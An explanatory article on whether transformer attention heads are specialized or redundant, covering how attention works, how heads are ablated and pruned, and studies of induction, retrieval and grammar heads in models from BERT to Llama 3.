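# When and why transformer attention heads become specialized or redundant

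## What an attention head does, and what "specialized" and "redundant" can mean

An attention head is the part of a transformer language model that carries information from one place in a text to another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and nearly all large language models now build on it. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel. An MLP, a small feed-forward network, then processes each position separately, so information from earlier words can reach a later position only through attention heads.

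Modern models have many heads. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, count 272 in Google's Gemma-3-4B, 1,024 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 1,152 in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers of 128 heads, or 16,128 in total, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues examined where the heads of their translation model attended and wrote that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that a head may also do nothing for a given token because another head already attends to that token and plays the same role. Both specialization and redundancy occur, and much of the argument about heads concerns how often each does and what would count as evidence.

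### One head, step by step

Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, and every head and MLP layer adds its output to it. Nothing overwrites the stream, so a later component can cancel an earlier one's output only by adding its negative. The stream is much wider (16,384 numbers per position in the largest Llama 3 model) than the vectors a single head works with (usually 64 or 128 numbers).

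From the residual stream $x_i$ at position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = x_i W_V$, where the three matrices hold weights that training has set. It then does the following:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

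The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$. The softmax in the middle formula turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the table of these weights is the head's attention pattern. The head averages the values with those weights, and the output projection $W_O$ converts the average back to the width of the residual stream. Positions later than $i$ get no weight, so the model can't use the tokens it has to predict. The divisor uses $d_k$, the number of entries in each query and key vector. Vaswani and colleagues added it because dot products tend to grow with $d_k$, and very large scores leave the softmax with almost no gradient.

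Suppose a head with $d_k = 4$ is processing "sat" in the text "the cat sat", and the query of "sat" has dot products of 2, 6 and 0 with the keys of "the", "cat" and "sat". Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives scores of 1, 3 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04 (they sum to one before rounding). Let the values be (0, 1) for "the", (2, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "sat". The weighted average is then (1.73, 0.16), which is mostly the value of "cat". If $W_O$ maps a pair $(a, b)$ to $(a, b, -a)$, the head's output is (1.73, 0.16, −1.73). Adding this to a residual stream of (0.5, 1, 1) at "sat" gives (2.23, 1.16, −0.73).

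If we subtract 100 from all three scores in this example, the weights do not change, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. A head therefore has no direct way to attend to nothing. When no earlier token is relevant, many trained heads put the weight on an attention sink, usually the first token. If we instead keep the original scores and set the value of "cat" to (0, 0), the head still puts 84 percent of its weight on "cat", but the weighted average shrinks to (0.04, 0.16).

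Where a head attends and what it writes are separate matters, and the algebra shows this if one writes the whole attention layer for a matrix $X$ with one row per token:

$$\text{Attention}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X\, W_{Q,i} W_{K,i}^{\top} X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) X\, W_{V,i} W_{O,i}$$

The four matrices of head $i$ affect its output only through two products. The QK circuit, $W_{Q,i} W_{K,i}^{\top}$, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, $W_{V,i} W_{O,i}$, determines what it writes once it attends. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this split with a thought experiment in which one runs an attention-only model, records every attention pattern, and runs the model again with those patterns frozen. The second run computes a linear function of the tokens.

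One can learn little, by contrast, from the individual matrices. Except where the way token position is encoded restricts it, one can multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix and adjust $W_K$ to compensate (Li and Shen, 2026, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*). Two heads with very different weights can therefore behave identically, so a fair comparison has to use the matrix products or the heads' behavior.

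### Why the heads in a layer are interchangeable

The formula above sums the heads' contributions, so their order does not matter. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the layer differently, joining the head outputs end to end and multiplying by one large output matrix, but Elhage and colleagues showed that splitting this matrix into one block per head gives the same result. Swapping head 3 and head 7 along with their weights therefore does not change what the layer computes. A label like "head 7 of layer 4" gives only a head's position, and the architecture assigns no job to that position. Any division of labor in a trained model comes from random starting weights and from training.

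Because the heads' outputs are added together, one can also split a head in two without changing what the model computes. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that a head is equivalent to two heads with the same QK circuit, one with a fraction $\alpha$ of the OV circuit and the other with $1 - \alpha$. A model with one copying head can therefore make the same predictions as a model with two weaker versions of that head.

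*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that if a set of heads all have different QK matrices, their outputs can cancel to zero on every possible input only if every OV matrix is zero. So no combination of other heads in a layer can exactly reproduce a head with a nonzero OV matrix on every input if its QK matrix differs from theirs. But the theorem covers all possible inputs, and a language model processes only text. On text, two heads with different QK matrices may still be close to interchangeable, so a claim that heads in a trained model are redundant nearly always means that they are redundant to some degree on some set of inputs.

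Most current models depart from the full symmetry. When a model generates text, it has to load the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step, which slows it down. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. With eight groups and a little extra training, Google's T5 XXL took 0.28 seconds per sample instead of 1.51, and its average score on a set of language tasks fell from 47.2 to 47.1. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, so four query heads share each set. Gemma 4 31B has 60 layers with 32 query heads each (*Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, 2026). The ten layers that attend to the whole text have 4 key-value heads, so eight query heads share each set, and the layers that attend only to nearby tokens have 16.

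Head counts in the literature normally refer to query heads. Each query head in a group has its own $W_Q$ and its own block of $W_O$, so it can attend and write differently from its neighbors, but the group shares $W_K$ and $W_V$, the other half of each circuit. This sharing may affect what the heads learn. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports three pairs of heads in Gemma-2 9B that share a group and push predictions in opposite directions. It suggests that the sharing helps such pairs develop, but the evidence is limited to these three pairs in one model.

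### Ways of removing a head

Researchers test whether a head matters by ablation, which means replacing its output with something else and seeing how the model's predictions change. The choice of replacement affects what the test measures. Zero ablation replaces the head's output $h(x)$ on input $x$ with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the average of $h$ over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with $h(x')$, the head's output on another input $x'$ drawn at random, and is usually repeated for many draws.

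If a head writes the constant 3 on every input, zero ablation removes that constant, which may do a lot of damage if later layers depend on it. Mean and resample ablation put back the same 3 and change nothing. If a head instead writes +2 on half of all inputs and −2 on the rest, mean ablation inserts 0, a value the head never produces, whereas resampling always inserts a value it does produce. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) prefers resampling because every replacement is a naturally occurring value. The effect of mean and resample ablation also depends on the reference set, because, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, they delete only information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every input is an English question, they leave intact whatever the head contributes to handling English questions in general.

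A replacement value can itself do harm. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deleting information from "spoofing", where the inserted value gives later layers false information about the input. They searched for the constant that does the least harm and tested it on GPT-2 small, a 144-head model from 2019, using sentences that must end with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the increase in loss with this constant was only 11% of the increase with zero ablation and 33% of the increase with mean ablation, so most of the damage from those two methods was spoofing. Sometimes the choice of replacement makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6% with zeros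 and 36.3% with means.

Even zeroing a head takes some care, because it has to happen before $W_O$ mixes the heads together. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's output after the mixing. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the faulty and correct versions gave almost unrelated rankings of the heads (a correlation of 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

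Pruning removes a head permanently, with or without further training. Sok and colleagues prune a head by setting its block of $W_O$ to zero, which is arithmetically the same as zero-ablating it on every input. Pruning differs from zero ablation only in being permanent, which matters a lot if the head does nothing on most inputs but something important on a few.

### Two tests of specialization

The easiest way to test what a head does is to look at its attention pattern. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) scores each head by how much attention it pays to the positions relevant to a given job, compared with what those positions would get if attention were spread evenly over all tokens. A candidate induction head (a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it) must score at least 50 times the even share. In the paper's 256-token test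 sequences, that is about a fifth of the head's attention, so a head can pass while most of its attention goes elsewhere.

The second test is to ablate the head and see whether the matching behavior suffers. Xu compares the damage with that from ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, since removing any heads from some layers does a lot of damage. Another control is needed to check whether the damage is specific to the matching behavior. Huang selected five heads in GPT-2 small using a copying task, and on held-out examples, ablating them affected copying far more than ablating random heads did. But the damage was not reliably specific to copying when Huang compared it with damage on arithmetic, and a larger rerun weakened the case for specificity. The ablations therefore show that these heads matter to the model, but don't establish that they are copying heads.

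The two tests can disagree in either direction. The "cat" head with a zero value vector has a selective pattern but writes next to nothing. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) describes the opposite case in OLMoE, an open model, where some heads lost the induction pattern during training but still mattered for induction, because they had switched to attending to the previous occurrence of the current token, an earlier step in the same computation. From here on, a specialized head is one with a describable function that persists across inputs and that intervention confirms.

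### Three kinds of redundancy

"Redundant" can describe at least three kinds of head. An idle head writes almost nothing on a given input. A duplicate head does the same thing as another head at the same time. A backup head contributes more to a task when another head is removed.

Idleness is the easiest to measure, because one can compare the size of a head's output with the average in its layer. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) used scores of this sort on 14 models. They found that on average they could zero more than 12 percent of heads while accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within 1 percent of the original. They chose the heads afresh for every input, so the result does not mean that 12 percent could be removed permanently. A head that is idle on one input may be active on another. The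 strongest induction head in Gemma-2-2B ranks 203rd of 208 on a measure of how far each head departs from its average behavior on ordinary web text, according to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026). Staying near its average is a weaker condition than writing almost nothing, but the ranking is still a reason not to call a head useless based on generic text alone.

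Only removing heads together reveals duplicates and backups. The losses below are invented. Loss is the model's penalty for poor predictions, so lower is better. The intact model has a loss of 2.00 in every row.

| Heads A and B | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed, for unrelated things | 2.20 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
| Both idle | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Duplicates of each other | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.60 |
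| A does the work, B is its backup | 2.10 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

Someone who removed only B would record a loss of 2.00 for both the idle head and the backup, and might prune both. The joint column distinguishes the two cases. With duplicates, removing either head raises the loss by 0.05 and removing both raises it by 0.60, because one copy is nearly enough to keep the correct token ranked first. The example assumes that one copy is nearly enough. If the model needed the full strength of both, removing either would hurt, and the pair would not look redundant.

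One can distinguish a duplicate from a backup by watching B while removing A. A duplicate was already doing the job, while a backup changes what it does when A is removed. Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, so B's output can respond to the loss of A only if B is in a later layer. Backups are one source of self-repair, the partial recovery of a behavior after an ablation. The practical difficulty is the number of combinations, since Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776 pairs of heads, not counting groups of three.

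Researchers interpret this in three ways. Some think a few specialized heads perform most of the useful computation, because removing a handful of well-chosen heads can wreck an ability while removing random ones has little effect. Others think many heads are redundant, because models stay accurate with a good share of their heads switched off, which would be surprising if every head were important. A third group thinks the single head is the wrong unit of analysis. Because the attention formula sums the heads' outputs, one function can be spread over several heads, and one head can serve several functions. Counting specialized and redundant heads may therefore reflect how the architecture divides attention into heads rather than how the model organizes its functions. The first two views can both describe the same model, since it could contain a dozen indispensable heads and hundreds that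 do little on any given sentence, but they disagree about what those less active heads are for. The third view questions whether it makes sense to ask what an individual head is for.

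## The view that a few specialized heads do most of the work

People who hold this view argue that a transformer needs certain operations, such as reading the previous word or fetching a name from earlier in a document, and that training concentrates each operation in a few heads. Researchers can find those heads, describe what they do, and break the corresponding ability by removing them, whereas removing the same number of other heads does little damage. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) stated this view in the subtitle of *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, "Specialized Heads Do the Heavy Lifting, the Rest Can ..." Their evidence came from small translation models, and later work extends the argument to language models with billions of parameters.

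### Which heads survive pruning in a translation model

Voita and colleagues trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French. Each model has an encoder, which processes the English sentence, and a decoder, which generates the translation. The encoder has six layers of eight heads, 48 in total, and they can attend both forward and backward. To find the important heads, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the score of the model's top output word back through the network and divides the credit among the heads. In each layer, a few heads got far more credit than the rest.

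Many of these heads had a recognizable attention pattern. A head counted as positional if it put its largest attention weight on the same adjacent position at least 90 percent of the time. A head counted as syntactic if it linked words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its direct object, and was at least 10 percent more accurate than a baseline that always guessed the most common distance between them. The baseline helps rule out heads that only track position, which would do well on adjectives because an adjective usually sits right next to its noun. In a model trained on film and television subtitles, the best head for finding an object's verb was right 84 percent of the time, against 46 percent for the baseline. For adjectives the figures were 81 and 80 percent, so no head qualified as syntactic for that relation. One head in the first layer attended to rare words. It picked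 out the rarest token in 66 percent of the subtitle sentences that contained any token outside the 500 most common, and a similar head appeared in all four models that the researchers examined.

That left the heads with no obvious function. They might be surplus, or they might do something vital that is hard to describe. To find out, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1 and let further training decide which gates to close:

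$$\text{MultiHead} = \text{Concat}_i(g_i \cdot \text{head}_i)\,W^O, \qquad L = L_{\text{xent}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{h} \big(1 - P(g_i = 0)\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{xent}}$ is the ordinary translation loss, and the sum is a penalty on open gates. Ideally the penalty would be the number of nonzero gates (the $L_0$ norm), but that number changes in jumps, and gradient-based training requires a smooth function. So the researchers drew each gate from the Hard Concrete distribution, which can produce exactly 0, exactly 1, or any value in between, and training adjusted the probabilities. The sum is then the expected number of open gates, which changes smoothly.

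The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping a head. If a gate is open with probability 0.9, closing it permanently lowers the penalty by $0.9\lambda$, which reduces the total loss if the translation loss rises by less than that. In practice, the gates ended up almost always open or almost always closed, so one can drop the closed heads at test time.

Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained model and kept training the encoder with the gates in place. They froze the decoder so that it could not take over the functions of pruned heads. On the standard English–Russian data, they removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lost 0.15 points of BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. On the simpler subtitles, they removed 44 heads and lost 0.25 points. The positional and syntactic heads were pruned last, and a subtitle model with 17 heads still had at least one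 head for every function they had identified.

This is good evidence that the readable heads matter, but weaker evidence that the other heads did nothing. The encoder's weights kept changing during pruning, so the surviving heads could take over functions from the heads that were removed, and some did. Positional heads, for example, began to track syntax as well. The extra heads also seem to help during training. When Voita and colleagues pruned heads throughout the model, from 144 to 26, BLEU fell from 29.6 to 28.90. A model that had the same 26 heads from the start reached only 28.41. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with few of them.

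### Heads that follow grammar in BERT

Similar heads also appear outside translation, a task that might need grammar more than others do. One example is BERT, a Google model from 2018 that learned from unlabeled English text, mainly by filling in hidden words. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) tested each of BERT's 144 heads by taking, for a given word, the other word that gets the most attention as the head's prediction. It compared these predictions with grammatical annotations of *Wall Street Journal* sentences. As in the translation work, the baseline always picks the word at a fixed distance.

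| Relation | Best single head (% correct) | Fixed-distance guess (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Noun and its determiner ("the cat") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb and its direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing. It chose a correct earlier mention 65 percent of the time, close to the 69 percent achieved by a hand-written rule system. BERT had no explicit training in either grammar or coreference.

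The bottom row shows that no single head is good at grammar overall. Particular heads are good at particular relations, as one would expect if heads divide the labor. But the division may be less clear-cut than the table suggests. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of work on the model, reports a hypothesis that several heads together encode relations like the direct object.

The direct-object head also shows how a specialized head can appear inactive. It attends from an object noun to the verb, but from words that are not nouns it mostly attends to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues estimated from gradients that, in the layers where heads attend to this token most, changing the amount of attention to it has little effect on BERT's output. They suggest that attending to the token is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function does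 not apply.

However, Clark and colleagues did not ablate any of these heads. Their results show where the heads attend, so by the previous section's standard the BERT heads are candidates for specialization rather than confirmed cases.

### How an induction head completes A B ... A

Researchers can explain how induction heads produce their behavior as well as describe their attention patterns. Elhage and colleagues found these heads in two-layer models without MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then defined them by two properties, measured on repeated random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output raises the model's score for the token it attends to (copying). Using random tokens prevents the model from relying on which words usually go together.

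Consider a text that consists of a start marker followed by A B C A. The model should predict B.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies the identity of each token one position forward. The residual stream at B now holds two pieces of information, "this is B" and "preceded by A". At C it holds "this is C" and "preceded by B".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the final position from the current token, A, and its keys from the "preceded by" information. Only the key at B matches. Suppose the match gives a score of 5 and every other position gets 0. The softmax then puts 97 percent of the weight on B.
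3. The OV circuit reads the identity of the attended token and raises that token's logit, the model's raw score for it as the next token. If full attention to a token adds 4 to its logit, B gains 3.9, while A and C gain less than 0.1 each. If the three were equally likely before, the probability of B rises from 33 to 96 percent.

Now suppose we zero the previous-token head. The keys no longer contain "preceded by" information, so all the scores are equal and the induction head spreads its weight evenly over the five positions. A occurs twice, so it gains 1.6, while B and C gain 0.8 each. The probability of B drops to 24 percent, which is lower than with neither head. Induction therefore requires two heads in different layers, although only one of them is called the induction head.

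A single layer can't do this, because an attention score depends only on what is in the residual stream at two positions. Without an earlier head, the stream at B contains nothing about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that each key became a mixture of its own and the previous token's key:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

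Training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models developed substantial in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models lack, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than usual. The researchers defined in-context learning as predicting later tokens better than earlier ones, and measured it by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th.

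They also ablated heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times counting repeats at different points in training. In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. For most other heads, ablation raised the in-context learning score, because the score is a difference between two losses and a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction can improve more by copying from the context.

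The evidence is much weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, and they rated the evidence there as correlational (induction heads and in-context learning both appear suddenly, at about the same point in training). In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that pass the induction test on random tokens and also respond to looser matches. One attends to the corresponding word in an earlier French or German version of a sentence. If loose matching of this kind accounts for most in-context learning, a small number of heads would explain a great deal, but a few examples aren't enough to tell how much it accounts for.

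### Retrieval heads in long documents

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that fetch facts from long documents. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question that the sentence answers. One needle recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. A head gets credit for copying a token if its largest attention weight falls on a token of the needle and the model is producing that same token at that moment. The head's score is

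$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens.

In models from four families (Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral), only about 3 to 6 percent of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. Between 45 and 73 percent scored exactly zero, which means they never did this kind of copying, though they may still have other functions.

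Ablation supports the idea that the high-scoring heads do the retrieving. When Wu and colleagues masked the top 50 heads, about 5 percent of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads did much less harm. With only the strongest heads masked, a model might retrieve just part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park. The damage was also fairly specific. In Mistral-7B, masking retrieval heads hurt answers about news articles the model had just read and step-by-step reasoning, in which the model has to keep referring back to the question. It made little difference when the model answered exam questions directly from what it had learned in training.

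The same heads handle retrieval before and after further training. Wu and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further for chat or longer texts, and the heads' retrieval scores correlated above 0.8. Between model families the correlation was below 0.1, which is expected because the comparison matches heads by their numbers, and those are arbitrary. Engineers already use this specialization to save memory. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) describes a method that keeps the keys and values of the whole text only for retrieval heads and discards distant tokens for all the others.

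A later paper, *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), complicates the idea of a fixed set by applying the copying criterion separately to each token that a model produced. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads met the criterion at each step, but 238 met it at least once. Masking the heads active at each step did far more damage than masking a similar number from a fixed list. This comparison somewhat favors the changing set, because the researchers chose those heads by checking which ones attended to the token the model was about to produce. Still, retrieval seems to involve about 1 percent of heads at a time and nearly a quarter of them over a whole test, rather than one small, fixed group.

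Copying is also the wrong criterion when the answer is in a picture, since there is no text to copy. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each head by its total attention from the question to the relevant passage or image, minus the total when the question is replaced with "N/A". In six models that read both text and images, 4.4 to 10.2 percent of heads accounted for half of the total positive score. This range is not directly comparable to Wu and colleagues' 3 to 6 percent, which comes from a different measure. Masking the top heads in Qwen3-VL-8B cut its score on questions about long documents from 48.2 to 5.7 percent, while masking random heads cut it to 32.2 percent.

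The image heads were less stable across input lengths than the text heads. Li and colleagues identified the top 5 percent of heads on inputs of 8,000 tokens and again on inputs of 128,000 tokens. The two sets shared 71 percent of their heads for text retrieval and 60 percent for image retrieval. The heads found on short inputs were still important on long ones. Masking them reduced image retrieval to zero on inputs of more than 100,000 tokens, and text retrieval to 9.1 percent. So a list of retrieval heads made at one length can miss many heads that matter at another, but still include enough of them that masking those heads disables retrieval.

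### Whole skills that depend on five heads

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* gives what may be the strongest current evidence that skills broader than copying and retrieval can also depend on only a few heads. Zeroing five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 points, but lowered its average on four general benchmarks by only 1.0 point. Across six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, removing five heads lowered mathematics scores by 22.8 to 60.5 points and general benchmark scores by at most 1.3 points. For writing code, the losses ranged from 6.9 to 49.0 points.

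To find the heads, the researchers switched off random subsets of the 1,024 heads, usually 100 or 200 times, instead of testing each head separately. They then fitted the linear model $y = \Phi x + \epsilon$, where each row of $\Phi$ records which heads were off in one run, $y$ holds the resulting accuracies, and $x_j$ is the estimated effect of removing head $j$. The fit favors solutions in which most of the effects are zero, so it needs far fewer runs than there are heads.

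Removing just two of the five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B causes a drop of 35 points. Earlier research on arithmetic had identified both heads and found that one tends to attend to the first number in an expression and the other to the second. They have a describable function, and the loss from removing them is large and fairly specific, so they come close to fitting the specialist view.

But showing that a few heads are indispensable doesn't show that they do most of the computation, because a model can also fail when it loses a small but necessary part. When the researchers instead kept the task-specific heads and switched off most of the others, the model performed poorly.

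The neat separation between skills is also partly a result of the method. The researchers set aside a few "universal" heads that affect several tasks. Zeroing a single one of these in Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores by 81.3 points in mathematics, 63.4 in code and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. The linear model also treats interactions between heads as noise, so it can underestimate the importance of a head when another head compensates for its loss.

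### A readable head that the model could lose

Early evidence against the specialist view came from a model that summarizes news articles. In *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) studied 64 of its heads: 32 in the encoder and 32 that the decoder uses to read the article. One decoder head seemed to focus on locations, but removing it made no statistically significant difference to summary quality, as measured by ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a human summary. The same was true of every other head except one that was explicitly trained to copy words from the article.

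Baan and colleagues then used Voita and colleagues' gates to prune 34 of the 64 heads, including the location head, and ROUGE-1 fell only from 38.76 to 38.67. A second model, identical except for its random seed, had no location head and scored 38.81.

Defenders of the specialist view can fairly reply that the location head does not count as specialized, because it failed the ablation test despite its readable attention pattern. The positional heads all survived pruning and made up almost half of the remaining heads, much as in the translation models. The measure of quality may also be too coarse. The two models had nearly equal average scores, but their scores on individual articles differed by eight points on average. A head that helped only with place names could easily make no visible difference to the overall average.

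Removing any one positional head from the full model also had no significant effect. After pruning, removing a single head made a significant difference in six cases, mostly strong positional heads. The experiment can't distinguish between two possible explanations. The full model may have contained duplicates or backups, so that no single positional head was essential until the others were removed. Or the remaining heads may have learned to do more during pruning, since the model kept training while the gates closed.

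Baan and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero, which made the attention patterns sharper. Nine heads mattered individually in this model, but the researchers could prune 43 heads, compared with 34 under the softmax, so the more readable heads were not harder to remove.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, avoided the problem of retraining by freezing the model's weights and learning only the gates. They fitted the gates twice on each task, once with a slight bias toward open and once toward closed. If a gate stays open both times, the head helps with the task. If it stays closed both times, the head interferes with the task. If the gate follows the bias, the head is irrelevant. In four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, about 26 percent of heads helped with syntax puzzles and 63 percent were irrelevant. For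 mathematics, 53 percent helped. So about half the heads seem to contribute to mathematics, even though losing five can ruin the model's performance on it.

Nam and colleagues also repeated each fit on the same model from ten random starting points. On the syntax puzzles, about 70 percent of heads helped in at least one of the ten fits, but no more than 1.5 percent helped in all of them. In mathematics, 18 to 38 percent helped in all ten. They conclude that a model contains several small sets of heads with little overlap, each of which is enough for the task. At least for syntax, the starting point largely determines which of these sets a fit finds.

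## The view that many heads are surplus

Some researchers think that a transformer has more heads than it needs, so many heads may have no important function to discover. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off heads in trained models, with no further training, and found that most of them made no measurable difference on their own. The same year, Voita and colleagues argued that specialized heads contribute most to a model's performance. Later experiments have removed up to 70 percent of a model's heads with little loss of accuracy, although the loss depends heavily on the metric.

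### Removing heads without retraining

Michel and colleagues used the larger English-to-French translation model from *Attention Is All You Need*, which has 16 heads in each attention layer, and a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They first zeroed one head at a time. The translation model's encoder uses 96 heads to process the English sentence. Removing any one of them changed the BLEU score by a statistically significant amount in only 8 cases, and in four of those the score rose. The largest drop was 0.53 points, from 36.05.

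Next they kept only the best head in a layer and zeroed the others. They could do this to any one of BERT's 12 layers without a significant loss. In the translation model, they chose the surviving head on one test set and measured the result on another, and the loss was not significant for half of the 18 attention layers. The clearest exception was the last of the layers in which the decoder attends to the English sentence. Cutting that layer to one head lowered BLEU on the first test set by 13.56 points, more than a third of the model's score.

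Pruning across the whole model requires a ranking, because nobody can test every combination of heads. Michel and colleagues gave each head a multiplier $\xi_h$, equal to 1 in the normal model and 0 when the head is off, and measured how sensitive the loss is to it:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\text{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \text{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

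Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on input $x$ and $\text{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output. Suppose the output is (2, −1) and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output is (0.1, 0.3). Their dot product is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so turning the head down slightly would raise the loss, which means the head is helping. If the product on another input is +0.1, the plain average of the two is zero, and the head would look irrelevant. The score averages the absolute values instead, which gives 0.1. One forward and one backward pass through the data give the scores of all heads.

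Michel and colleagues then removed heads 10 percent at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring. The translation model could lose 20 percent of its heads and BERT 40 percent before performance noticeably suffered, but performance dropped sharply after that. On three other language tasks, BERT could lose 50 to 60 percent. In the translation model, the easiest heads to prune were those the encoder and decoder use to attend to their own text, and keeping 20 percent of them was enough for reasonable translations. Translation quality collapsed when more than 60 percent of the heads the decoder uses to attend to the English sentence were removed.

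Removing almost any single encoder head does little harm to the translation model, but removing much more than a fifth of its heads together does harm it. Some of the heads that look surplus when removed one at a time must therefore be duplicates or backups of one another.

A gradient score measured on the intact model can rank both heads in a duplicate pair near the bottom, because neither seems to matter much while the other is in place. The pruning procedure then removes both. Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, try to avoid this problem by grouping heads with similar attention patterns and keeping the most sensitive head from each group. After further training, their pruned models did better than those from rival methods on two classification tasks, especially when few heads remained. Similar patterns are only a rough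 sign of duplication, though, because two heads can attend to the same token and produce different outputs.

### A much larger model, and heads chosen at random

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) applied the same kind of score to OPT-66B, a Meta language model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. They tested it on 14 tasks, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning, without retraining it. Average accuracy changed little until they had removed about 70 percent of the heads, or about 15.7 billion parameters. On two tasks, accuracy without worked examples in the prompt was higher after pruning.

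Removing MLP layers reduced accuracy much sooner than removing heads did. Without worked examples, the model could lose about 20 percent of its MLP layers before accuracy declined, and with examples it could lose only about 10 percent. Without examples, removing 70 percent of the heads and 20 percent of the MLP layers together lowered average accuracy by 5 points.

Bansal and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each task and each number of worked examples, so the 70 percent they removed for one task may include heads they kept for another. The rankings overlapped substantially, and a single ranking based on all 14 tasks carried over to new datasets with varying success. Still, the 70 percent figure applies to one task at a time, and presumably fewer heads can be removed from a model that must perform every task.

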